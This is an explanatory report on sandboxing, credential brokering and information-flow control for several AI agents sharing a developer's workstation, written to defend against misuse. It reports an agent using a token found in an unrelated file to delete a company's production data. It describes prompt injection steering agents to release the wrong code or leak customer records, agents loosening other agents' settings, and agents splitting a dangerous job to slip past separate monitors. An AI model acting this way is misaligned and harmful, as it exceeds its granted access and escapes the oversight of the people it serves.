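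**Linux.** Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program restrict its own access to files without administrator rights. Every program it starts inherits the restrictions and can't remove them. Dana can therefore restrict any vendor's agent by starting it from a small launcher that first restricts itself. Some vendors apply Landlock themselves. Origin notes that Codex CLI uses it together with seccomp, which filters system calls.

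OpenShell, an open-source project from the chipmaker NVIDIA, packages these protections for agents. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent*, an owner lists which paths an agent may read and which it may also write, and the kernel blocks access to the rest. To change the lists, the owner must destroy the sandbox and make a new one. NVIDIA's claim that this is the strongest method available is promotional. A flaw in the kernel could defeat these protections. Microsoft is developing small virtual machines for riskier work, and cites research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason.

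Red Hat includes OpenShell in its OpenShift AI platform as a Developer Preview and shows Claude Code running inside OpenShell after a few environment variable changes. It also supplies ready-made packages for Codex, OpenClaw and other agents. The agent's vendor doesn't have to opt in, but someone has to start the agent inside the sandbox. OpenShift is for company servers, so Dana would need a version of OpenShell suited to a workstation.

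**macOS.** Apple's sandbox, called Seatbelt, can limit which files and network connections a program can use. Apple requires sandboxing for Mac App Store apps, but developers who distribute software elsewhere can leave it out. Codex CLI applies Seatbelt to itself, and MXC uses it on Macs. An owner can also start another vendor's agent under Seatbelt with a command-line tool, although Apple has marked the tool as deprecated.

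macOS enforces its privacy permissions whether or not an app's vendor agrees. The user must approve before an app can open the Documents or Downloads folder, read the calendar or record the screen. But macOS generally assigns the permission to the app that the user opened, which for Agent A is the terminal. Once Dana gives the terminal access to Documents, any agent she starts from it has access too. These permissions also don't cover most of the hidden folders where development tools keep credentials.

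| Mechanism | Status | Must the agent's vendor opt in? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account for each agent | Long established on all three systems | No |
| Defender's discovery of local agents | Preview | No, but Defender must recognize the agent |
| Windows agent accounts and workspace | Preview as of December 2025 | Yes |
| MXC process containers | Generally available since October 2026 | Normally yes |
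| MXC session isolation | Preview announced in June 2026 | Normally yes |
| Intune ceiling for MXC | Rolling out since November 2026 | Yes |
| Landlock | Part of the Linux kernel | No, the owner's launcher can apply it |
| OpenShell | Developer Preview on Red Hat's platform | No, if the owner starts the agent inside it |
| Seatbelt | Part of macOS | Usually, though an owner can apply it with a deprecated tool |
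| macOS privacy permissions | Part of macOS | No, but they apply to the app that starts the agent |

Most mechanisms that can restrict any vendor's agent depend on how the agent is started. If Dana chooses the account and sandbox before the harness runs, she doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, but if the harness has to request its own container, she relies on the vendor to build that in.

### Filling in the permission table

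An operating system can store an access matrix by column or by row. An access-control list stores a column, so each file carries a list of the accounts that may use it. A capability belongs to a row. It is a reference that programs can't forge, and any program that holds it gets access. With access-control lists, Dana can easily check who can open the customer data file, but she has to search every file to learn what Agent C can open. Capabilities make it easy to check what Agent C can open, but hard to check who can open a particular file. Desktop systems mostly use lists on files. A sandbox policy is a useful complement to these lists because it puts one agent's access in one place, though it isn't a set of capabilities.

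Dana's table has a row for each agent.

| | Source repository | Customer data file | Deployment token | Mailbox | Internet | Agents' settings files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Read and write | None | Use only for a release Dana approves | None | Vendor's service, code host, package sites | Read its own |
| **Agent B** | Read and write | None | None | None | Vendor's service, package sites | Read its own |
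| **Agent C** | None | None | None | Read and draft | Open web | Read its own |

Agents A and B can both change the repository because Dana asks them to write code. She can put their accounts in a group that has write access to its folder, but permissions can't stop them from overwriting each other's work. Agent C has no access because it doesn't need the code to sort mail, and a stranger's message could otherwise lead it to change a file that the coding agents trust.

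None of the agents can open the customer data file, because no current task needs it. Dana should ask whether the company still needs the file. If fixing a future bug requires similar data, she can give Agent A a file of invented records.

File permissions can't let Agent A use the deployment token without also letting it read and copy the token. Until Dana has separate software that performs releases on request, Agent A's account should have no access to the token file, and she should run releases herself. Agent B edits code and Agent C handles mail, so neither needs the token.

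Agents A and B have no mailbox access because their tasks come from Dana, and strangers' messages would only expose them to injected instructions. Agent C needs to read mail and prepare replies, but Dana sends them. The host can't let Agent C read mail while blocking it from sending, since both may use an encrypted connection to the same mail service. The mail service has to enforce that limit through the permissions on Agent C's token.

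Both coding agents need internet access to their vendors' services, where the models run, and to the sites that supply software packages. Agent A also needs access to the code host because Dana has it upload finished work. Agent B doesn't, since its changes go through the same repository. Agent C gets the open web because Dana can't list in advance every page it might need. This is the riskiest permission in the table, since an agent that reads private mail and can contact any site could send the mail anywhere. Even if Agent C could only view pages, its page requests could carry data. Dana could give Agent C a second account for browsing, with no access to the mailbox, but the separation would fail if the two accounts shared files.

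Each agent can read its own settings, since its harness needs them to start. It can't read the others' settings, which sometimes contain credentials for connected tools. No agent can write to any settings file.

### Protecting the settings files

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that an agent can loosen another agent's limits if it can write to that agent's settings. The host should therefore prevent every agent from writing to any agent's settings, including its own. This rule has to be enforced on the host because a vendor can protect its own product's files but can't be expected to track where its competitors store theirs.

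Separate accounts keep Agent B from writing to Agent A's home folder, but Agent A can still change any of its own settings stored there. Dana should therefore make an administrator account the owner of the settings and let each agent only read them. On Linux and macOS, she has to protect the folder as well as the file, because a program that can write to a folder can usually replace a read-only file inside it. Some harnesses also accept settings from a system folder that only an administrator can change, and those settings override the user's own.

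Settings inside the repository are harder to protect because several harnesses read a settings file from the project folder, where Agents A and B need to write. Landlock has no simple way to keep one file read-only in a folder that it has made writable. Dana can have the sandbox present the settings file as read-only, or use a sandbox that supports denied paths. She should also create any missing settings file that a harness would look for, even if she leaves it empty, so that an agent can't supply it. When she downloads a colleague's work, she should review changes to these files, since they may include a harmful setting.

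The protection has to cover whatever the settings refer to. If a read-only settings file makes the harness run a checking script that the agent can edit, the agent can still disable the check. The harness's own program files need the same protection.

This will make some things less convenient. A harness that has an option to remember approvals may save them in its settings file, which will now fail. Updates may need an administrator. Dana will have to make such changes herself from the administrator account, which no agent should ever use. This means that lasting changes to an agent's limits go through her.

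### How access creeps back

An agent that Dana failed to find still runs under her account, so denying access by default doesn't stop it. She can reduce the damage it could do by removing her everyday account's access to resources she rarely uses. If only the administrator account can open the customer data file, a forgotten agent can't read it, and neither can a new one she installs in a hurry.

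A child process normally runs under the account of the program that started it, and on Linux it also inherits any Landlock limits. This is mostly helpful, because Agent A's build scripts can't open more than Agent A can. But a child process also inherits environment variables. If Dana starts Agent A from a terminal session that contains the deployment token, the agent may receive the token even though its account can't open the file that stores it. She should start each agent with only the environment variables it needs.

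If Agent A starts Agent B's harness, the new process runs with A's permissions, regardless of what the table lists for Agent B. An agent can also gain access by asking a more powerful background service to run a program for it, because the program then gets the service's access. Container management software often includes such a service, with full control of the machine. Dana has to treat access to that service as a separate permission, and none of her agents should have it by default.

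The most common failure is that repeated refusals lead the user to grant too much access. Agent A's build stops because it can't reach a package site, so Dana allows the site. The build stops again because it can't access a cache folder in her home folder, and then again over another. After the fifth interruption, she gives the agent access to her whole home folder. Each request was reasonable, but Agent A now has nearly all the access it had when it ran under her account.

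Newer tools try to make narrow exceptions easier. When OpenShell blocks a connection, it tells the agent which rule is missing, and the agent can propose one. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and can explain a rejection so that the agent tries a narrower request. OpenShell can also approve low-risk proposals automatically. It first checks whether the new rule would let the agent reach internal network addresses, send traffic that OpenShell can't inspect to a service for which the agent has credentials, use those credentials at a new destination, or make a new kind of request where it already uses them.

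Those checks are sensible and don't rely on the agent's explanation. But three of the four concern credentials, and none of them tests whether the task needs the new connection. A proposal to contact an unfamiliar public website might pass, which would be a serious risk if the sandbox contained confidential files. A long series of such approvals could leave the agent with access that nobody would have granted in one step.

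A fixed upper limit on each agent's access is a better defense than judging each request separately. Dana can list the most access each agent may ever have and store the list where only the administrator account can change it. She can then approve small additions within that limit, set them to expire, and remove any that an agent hasn't used. The customer data file stays outside the limit for all three agents, even if tasks repeatedly fail without it.

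## Issuing and limiting credentials

Under Dana's permission table, she has to run every release herself, because an agent that can read the deployment token can also copy it. The company's servers receive only a request and the token, so they can't tell what the file permissions on Dana's workstation are, which agent sent the request or why the release is being made. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

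The separate accounts also came too late to protect this token, because any of the three agents may already have copied it into a log, a script or a saved conversation. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026), an article from the software company Postman, cites the security firm GitGuardian's finding that a live secret ends up in an average of eight places on the same machine. Dana should cancel the old token and create one that no agent has read.

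In April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor ran into a credential problem while doing routine work in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent found another token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting service. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the founder did not know it could also delete production data, and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe* adds that Railway later recovered the data and introduced a 48-hour period in which customers can undo a deletion.

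A rule on the host could have kept the agent from reading that file. Once the agent had the token, only Railway could have limited what it did.

### Four ways to supply a token

Suppose Dana asks Agent A to put version 214 of the company's product on its servers. She could arrange the credential in four ways.

| Arrangement | What a thief could do with the agent's copy | How Dana cuts off one agent | What someone has to run |
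|---|---|---|---|
| One shared token | Anything the token permits, until someone cancels it | Cancel the token for everyone | Nothing extra |
| A token for each agent | Anything that agent's token permits, until someone cancels it | Cancel that agent's token | A list of tokens, with a way to replace them |
| A short-lived token for each task | The task's operations, for a few minutes | Stop issuing tokens to it | A service that issues tokens |
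| A broker | Nothing, because the agent has no copy | Remove it from the broker's rules | The broker, with rules for each remote service |

When agents share a token, Agent A reads it from a file and sends it to the server with the release request. The server checks that the token permits releases and installs version 214. It would do the same if Agent C sent the request. Shared tokens are attractive because they are convenient. NIST, the US standards agency, observes that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running.

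Many companies do something similar. Postman surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about their APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. About four in ten hadn't worked out how to handle credentials and identity for agents, and about a third had given every agent its own identity.

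In Postman's survey, companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better organized in most respects and more likely to give agents their own identities. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that never design APIs first. The API-first companies also run many more agents, which may explain the gap, but the survey shows only a correlation. Their respondents were also more often executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do. The percentages count companies, so they don't measure what share of agents use shared credentials. Postman sells a credential broker, so it benefits if these figures alarm people.

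If each agent has its own token, Dana creates one for Agent A that permits releases and stores it where only Agent A's account can read it. Agent A attaches it to the request as before, but the server can now look up which agent the token belongs to, apply that agent's limits and record its name. Agents B and C get no release token. If Agent A misbehaves, Dana can cancel its token without interrupting anyone else's work.

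The drawback is mostly bookkeeping. Three agents that each use six services could need 18 tokens, and someone has to replace them periodically and cancel them when an agent is no longer used. In Postman's survey, only 9% had a process for retiring an agent. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends tying a personal agent's keys to its user, so that removing the user also revokes the keys. That would help if Dana left the company, but not if she stopped using Agent A. Until she cancels the token, Agent A can still release software, whether or not she asks it to.

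A short-lived token limits how long a leaked credential can be used. When Dana approves the release, a token service creates a token that permits one kind of operation for ten minutes. Agent A attaches it to the request, and the server checks both the permission and the time. A copy left in a log is useless the next day. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's identity. The open-source platform it describes, which can run Claude Code and Codex, gives each run a new network identity and deletes it when the run stops.

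The token service still has to establish which agent is requesting a token. In a common design, the agent proves its identity with a permanent secret, which a thief could copy and use to request new tokens. Dana has a better option because each agent now has its own account. When a program on the same computer connects to the token service, the service can use the kernel to identify the account the program runs under. This method doesn't require agents to hold a secret or vendors to agree to it.

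Short-lived tokens can also expire before a task is finished. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, notes that such tasks need a safe way to renew their tokens. If the agent can renew the token itself, it effectively has a long-lived credential. Canceling a token early may not work, because some services check only its signature and expiry time. Even a ten-minute token gives an agent enough time to do damage, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

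With a broker, Agent A never receives the token. The broker is a small program that runs under its own account, the only one that can read the token file. Agent A sends it a request to release version 214. The broker gets the requesting account's identity from the kernel, checks its rules and, for a release, requests Dana's approval. If she approves, the broker connects to the server, adds the token to the request and returns the result without the token. Dana can cut off Agent A by deleting a line from the broker's rules, leaving the token in place.

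Writing the rules takes work. Chehab describes a sales agent at Postman that needed 16 credentials from 12 providers and access to 42 endpoints (API addresses that each handle a particular kind of request). Postman could derive that list from the agent's code because its staff had written the agent. Dana can't do that with her vendors' products, so she would need something closer to the method Postman used for its employees. Postman ran the broker on their laptops for two weeks, observed which services they used, and then wrote the rules. Dana would have to review the results, because an agent may have used services it didn't need.

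Agyn's related design puts each secret in the container of the tool that uses it, never in the agent's container. But the platform runs on Kubernetes, software for managing containers across servers, and needs several supporting services. That is a lot to maintain for one workstation. Dana could get much of the benefit from a release script that runs under its own account and accepts only a version number.

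An agent from any vendor can use such a script if it can run commands. The credentials a harness uses internally are harder to remove. Agent C's harness itself signs in to the mailbox, and every harness signs in to its vendor's service. A broker can supply those credentials only if the harness lets Dana route its connections through the broker.

### Acting for Dana without passing as Dana

If an agent uses Dana's own token, the service records that Dana made the request. South calls this impersonation and argues that delegation should replace it. Under delegation, Dana signs in to her company's identity service and asks Agent A to do something. Agent A proves its own identity separately. The identity service then issues an "on-behalf-of" token that names Dana and identifies Agent A as the agent acting for her. Naming both makes the action easier to trace later.

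The server can then refuse anything that either of them may not do. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, add the circumstances of the task as a third limit. Written with sets of permitted operations, the rule is an intersection:

allowed = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

Suppose Dana has asked Agent A for a trial release on the company's test server. The three sets might be:

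P(Dana) = {view status, release to test, release to production, delete server}

P(Agent A) = {view status, release to test, release to production, change web addresses}

P(task) = {view status, release to test}

Dana and Agent A have three operations in common, and the task permits two of those:

allowed = {view status, release to test}

When working for Dana, Agent A can't delete a server, although Dana can. It also can't change web addresses for her, although it has that permission because a colleague uses it for the company's website. Dana's token would let the agent delete the server, while having only its own token would let it change web addresses for Dana, who isn't allowed to do that herself.

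The same rule should apply when Agent A starts a helper. Surapani and colleagues say that authority should only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next, so the helper could get permission to view the server's status but not to release to production. South warns that current systems lack clear ways to narrow authority at each step.

Delegation also requires a person, who in the system that Malik and colleagues describe must have an active session. This makes it difficult for agents to handle incidents after hours, and Agent C would have the same problem when it sorts mail overnight. Dana could approve a limited set of mail operations in advance, but without knowing which messages would arrive.

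### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within the intersection and still use its authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a version of this problem at a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler's permission covered that file, so it overwrote the billing records even though the user had no right to change them.

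The compiler was a deputy with two permissions, its own to keep statistics and the user's to save output. When it opened a file, it could not indicate which permission it was using. Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which an agent uses its user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted text. Suppose Dana asks Agent A to release version 214, and a bug report it reads while doing so contains an instruction to release an unfinished version instead. Dana and Agent A may both release to production, and the task calls for a production release, so the intersection of the three permits releasing the unfinished version.

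A capability tied to one request would stop the substitution. When Dana approves version 214, the broker creates a reference for that release only. The reference covers one server and one set of files, identified by a digital fingerprint, and it works once within the next hour. Agent A has no other authority to release anything, so if it asks to release the unfinished version, the broker refuses.

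The same approach would have saved Hardy's billing file. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only the open file. If the launcher has no more authority than the user, it can't open the billing file, so the compiler never receives it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that capabilities and access control are fundamentally different. So they differ in more than whether a computer stores the permission table by row or by column.

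Capabilities work best if the agent holds few at a time. If Agent A had references for releases to two customers' servers, injected text could still cause it to use the wrong one. The reference also doesn't show whether version 214 is safe. If injected text led Agent A to add harmful code before Dana approved the release, the broker would release that code.

### Eight months at a cloud provider

Malik and colleagues, all at Microsoft, report on a system that has run for eight months at a major cloud provider. It controls more than 20 agents that help operate network equipment in hundreds of data centers. Each request must pass checks on five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values the agent supplies, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. The team responsible for each tool writes its rules.

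In that time, they recorded no unauthorized writes (changes to a system or its data), and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. This is evidence that an organization can check every request without slowing its agents much. The agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set, often because the model had hallucinated abilities, so denying access by default was useful even without an attacker.

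The record provides less evidence on whether agents can safely hold powerful credentials. The rules denied agents all write access to the core platform and network devices. When an agent decided that one of these needed a change, it had to call a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people had written, reviewed and tested. The paper reports that the agents resolved more than 1,400 tasks and that there were 1,474 playbook runs. The absence of unauthorized writes to the most sensitive systems is mainly evidence for keeping write credentials for those systems away from agents.

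"Unauthorized" also means only that an operation broke the rules. If an agent chose the wrong playbook and the rules allowed it, the resulting change would count as authorized. The 47 blocked attempts don't include any that went undetected, and the paper reports no trial in which attackers tried to defeat the system. Even if each playbook run were an independent test, zero failures in 1,474 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 500. The amount of activity is also unclear, since the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day but the results table lists 450.

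Dana can still copy the playbook arrangement on a small scale with her release script, because Agent A can ask for a release but can't add steps to it.

### Coarse tokens, browser sessions and broker failures

All of this assumes that Dana can get a suitably narrow token. Chehab says most services don't offer fine-grained permissions. Postman has a commercial reason to say so, but the PocketOS token is consistent with that claim. A broker can make up for a broad token by allowing only certain endpoints. This works less well when one address handles many operations, as is typical of GraphQL, the type of API that the PocketOS token was for. The broker would then have to inspect the contents of each request to allow a change of web address but refuse a deletion. Where that is impractical, Dana can create a second account with fewer rights at the service and use a token from that account.

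A logged-in browser session is also a credential. When Dana signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with later requests so she doesn't have to sign in again. An agent that controls the browser can act as Dana without her password. South warns that such agents bypass the controls that services place on their APIs. If Agent C used Dana's browser profile, it could open the hosting service's website and press the delete button, even if the broker would refuse the same operation.

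Agent C should therefore have its own browser profile, under its own account, with none of Dana's logins. If it needs a site that requires a login, she can create a limited account there. Some sites also require a password or a physical security key before a risky action. This helps only if Agent C can't supply it, so Dana shouldn't save her passwords in its profile.

The broker can fail. DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains* advises treating the server that issues agents' tokens as core infrastructure because every delegation goes through it. The same applies to Dana's broker. If the broker stops, her agents can't use any service behind it. That is inconvenient but safe, provided the broker refuses requests it can't check. Dana can keep an emergency release token in the administrator account, which no agent uses.

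The broker holds all the secrets in one place, which would make a break-in worse. Before the broker, however, the agents could read the same secrets from ordinary files. A small broker that contains no AI model and never interprets web pages or mail as instructions is easier to defend and verify than three harnesses. That advantage shrinks if Dana keeps adding features. She should give the broker the narrowest token each service offers, so that an intruder would get a token for releases and not the password to the company's hosting account.

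## Deciding which agents may share a host

Dana can't tell what her agents can do together by checking her permission table one cell at a time. Suppose Agent A has to reproduce a bug that appears only with real customer records. Dana lets it read the customer data file but blocks its network access. She also switches it to a model that runs on the workstation, since a remote model would send everything Agent A reads to the vendor's servers. In the same week, she gives Agent C access to the repository so that it can answer colleagues' questions about the code and update the project's notes.

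| | Customer data file | Source repository | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Read | Read and write | None |
| **Agent C** | None | Read and write | Open web |

Each row looks reasonable. Agent A can read the records but can't send them anywhere, and Agent C can send data anywhere but can't read the records.

### Following the arrows

To combine the rows, Dana can draw a graph with a point for each agent and each resource. If an agent may read a resource, she draws an arrow from the resource to the agent. If it may write to the resource, she draws an arrow from the agent to the resource. The arrows show which way data can move, and four of them form a path:

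customer data file → Agent A → repository → Agent C → internet

A short program can find such paths by starting with the customer data file and repeatedly adding whatever the arrows lead to:

R₀ = {customer data file}

R₁ = R₀ ∪ {Agent A}

R₂ = R₁ ∪ {repository}

R₃ = R₂ ∪ {Agent C}

R₄ = R₃ ∪ {internet}

Customer data can reach the internet even if each agent obeys its own limits and there is no attacker. For example, Agent A might save a few real records as test data, and Agent C might quote that data in an answer to an outside contractor.

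An attacker could also use the arrows that run the other way, from the internet through Agent C and the repository to Agent A. Agent A is the only agent that can read the customer records, and the attacker can send it instructions to copy them into the repository, where Agent C will find them.

A group of agents that pass data or requests to one another can do whatever their combined permissions allow. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, describes a study in which individually harmless contributions added up to a privacy violation. The survey concludes that this is the kind of leak that controls on single steps address least.

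*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a similar calculation for whole companies. An arrow joins two agents if one can write something the other can read. If they can message each other directly, the arrow runs both ways, because a helper that only receives tasks can still influence the sender through its answers.

Parisel's method drops arrows that score below a threshold. The score depends mainly on how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. The base score is 1/2 if the resources share only the company as a whole, 1/8 if they share a division, and four times smaller for each further level they share. It is then multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 to account for sensitivity. Dropping arrows may help a company with thousands of agents, but Dana should keep every arrow. Her agents all work in one small part of one company, so their arrows would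 score low, and a threshold might drop the ones that matter to her.

A vendor might instead offer Dana a certificate that its agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that certifying agents individually isn't enough to determine whether a pair is safe. Their proof uses senders, which only send a fixed number, and receivers, which run a dangerous program if they receive a particular number. Sender 1 is harmless with receiver 2, and sender 2 is harmless with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents must include all four to allow both pairs. But that list would also allow sender 1 with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

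Nobody builds coding agents like that, but Agent A and Agent C have the same problem in a more ordinary form. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents can split a dangerous job so that each agent's monitor covers only a harmless piece. A monitor that could read every agent's context would cover the whole job, but agents from different companies usually have separate monitors. Dana can see all the permissions on her workstation, so she is better placed than any of her vendors to spot this risk.

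### Channels missing from the graph

The calculation can find a path only through resources that Dana has listed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Besides obvious channels such as files and messages, the program could use much less obvious ones. It could encode data in the bill for its services, in the pattern of opening and closing a file that its owner is also trying to open, or in how heavily it uses the computer.

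Lampson sorts these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. On Dana's workstation, storage includes the repository, the shared temporary folder and perhaps the clipboard. Agent C's web requests are a legitimate channel that can carry more information than it should. Two agents could in principle signal through the load on the processor, but a leak through a forgotten folder is much more likely, because signalling would require both agents to take part and the rate would be low.

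Some network access is also easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a network-testing command run without approval. An attacker could inject text that made the agent use this command to send secrets off the machine. With such a flaw, Dana's graph would be missing an arrow to the internet. The paper analyzes 11 attacks on agents and classes all of them as failures to control where information flows, though the cases were chosen to illustrate such principles.

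One of Lampson's rules is that a confined program must keep no memory between runs. Most agents break this rule because they save conversations and notes. If Agent A reads the customer records on Monday and Dana restores its network access on Tuesday, the data can leave without Agent C's help. The graph should therefore include every permission an agent has had since Dana last cleared its memory.

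Lampson also requires that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. The same reasoning applies when programs communicate through files. To keep the customer records from leaking, Dana would have to confine both Agent A and Agent C, but Agent C can't do its job without the internet. So the two agents shouldn't share the repository while Agent A has the records.

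Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Dana's calculation can therefore show that two agents shouldn't share a host, but not that sharing would be safe.

### When agents can change the permissions

The graph also assumes that the permission table stays the same. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems in which programs can change the table. Its model has a permission table, called an access matrix, and a list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. One command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

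They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. The proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's tape, ownership puts the rows in order, and other rights record the symbols on the tape and the state of the machine. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict whether that right leaks could also predict whether any such machine finishes, which no algorithm can do.

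Safety can be decided for some more limited systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but such systems can't have a command that both creates a file and makes its creator the owner. If no command can create anything, an algorithm exists but might take impractically long. Forbidding the removal of rights doesn't help, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a more promising system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year, in which the time needed to decide safety grows in proportion to the size of the system.

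In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The proof about one-change commands wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. The main theorem still holds after these corrections.

Dana can avoid the general problem by letting only the administrator account change permissions. The graph is then fixed, and the calculation always finishes, in a fraction of a second for a graph this small. She should leave the administrator account out of the graph. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted parties before testing, because anyone who can grant every right makes every system look unsafe.

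Separate accounts alone don't fix the table, because each agent can still share the files it creates. Agent A could make a file readable to everyone, and Agent C could then open it. Unless a sandbox limits each agent to listed paths, Dana should draw arrows between all the agents on the host.

### Apps that lend their permissions

A related problem remained on Android after each app had its own account and permissions. An app without permission to do something could get an app with permission to do it. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues examined 872 apps and found 320 that both held significant permissions and had an unprotected way for other apps to send them requests. This didn't prove that those apps were flawed, but when the researchers looked more closely at the apps that came with the phone, they found 15 working attacks through five of them. The Settings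 app, for instance, would turn location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the right message.

Felt and colleagues didn't expect app developers to fix this, since the harm fell on users and not on the careless app. They changed the operating system so that an app receiving a request kept only the permissions that it and the sender both had:

P(receiver, after) = P(receiver, before) ∩ P(sender)

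The modified Android blocked all the attacks they had found. To avoid disrupting the user, it handled such requests in a separate copy of the receiving app, so the copy on the screen kept its permissions. Replies didn't reduce any app's permissions, because otherwise too many apps would have stopped working.

Dana can't rely on her vendors to cooperate either, so a rule in the operating system is attractive. If Agent C could send Agent A a request, the rule would leave Agent A with access to the repository but not the customer data file. But her agents communicate through files, and the Android change applied only to messages that passed through the system. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that an app could store a request and act on it later with full permissions. They also left out apps that legitimately obtain data and then share it, which is how the customer records would leak.

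*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* covers both apps that collude and apps that attackers trick. The design it describes checks the chain of apps behind a request and has the kernel control access to files and local network connections. Dana needs both kinds of protection, but extending the Android rule to files would make Agent A lose permissions whenever it read something Agent C had written. A shared repository would then soon reduce both agents to the few permissions they have in common.

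### What labels cost

Information-flow labels let the host restrict data according to where it came from. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. In a simple version, data is either "public" or "customer", and anything made from both kinds gets the stricter label:

label(output) = the strictest label among the inputs

A destination accepts only data whose label it permits. When Agent A reads the customer data file, it takes on the "customer" label, and so does anything it writes to the repository afterward. If Agent C reads those files, it takes on the label too, and the host blocks its internet access. On days when nobody opens the customer data file, both agents can use the repository freely, which a fixed permission table wouldn't allow. A second set of labels can mark text from strangers as untrusted and prevent any agent that has read it from releasing software.

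Labels cause trouble because they spread. Suppose Agent A adds a test to the repository after reading the customer records. Agent B runs the tests, reads the new file and takes on the "customer" label. It can no longer contact its vendor's service, where its model runs, so it stops working. The test may not contain any customer data, but the host cannot determine whether it does.

Engineers can trace which inputs affect which outputs in older programs, but a language model mixes everything it reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a defender can currently assume only that a model's output carries all the labels of its inputs. Before long every file has every label, so the labels can't be used to tell files apart.

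In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread with more than 9,000 random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls. They marked some calls as sensitive and passed the label to every agent that received the data, including agents that only forwarded it. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under its label. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents, and connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three.

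Concentrating the sensitive calls in particular agents lowered the share in every arrangement. Using more agents also lowered it, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that someone or something must be able to remove labels safely.

No AI model took part in the simulation, and the host might still allow a call that runs under a label, so these percentages don't predict what Dana would lose. The results on arrangement are more useful to her. They suggest giving the customer records to only one agent and not using a repository as one shared place for everything, although most people do.

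A better estimate of which inputs influenced an output would also help. *Sightline* (2026) tests a method that removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels from an agent running a small open model, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That may be good enough for ordinary company documents, but the miss rate is too high for customer records, and half of the unnecessary labels would remain.

Dana could remove labels herself after checking that a file contains no customer data. This is practical for one test file, but with hundreds she would soon approve them without reading, as people do with other prompts. On her workstation, labels make most sense as a temporary measure during a job that needs the customer records.

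### Breaking the path

When the calculation finds a forbidden path, removing any one of its arrows breaks it.

| Arrow | How Dana can remove it | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data file → Agent A | Give Agent A invented records | The bug may not appear |
| Agent A → repository | Give Agent A a private copy and review its changes | Time for each review |
| Repository → Agent C | Take away Agent C's read access | Its answers about the code |
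| Agent C → internet | Block its network access | Most of its usefulness |

Removing a shared resource is the most dependable choice. Dana should try using invented records, which keep the customer data file out of every agent's reach. If debugging requires the real records, she can remove Agent C's access to the repository until the job is done. She should then repeat the calculation, because the agents may still be connected through a temporary folder or a service they both use.

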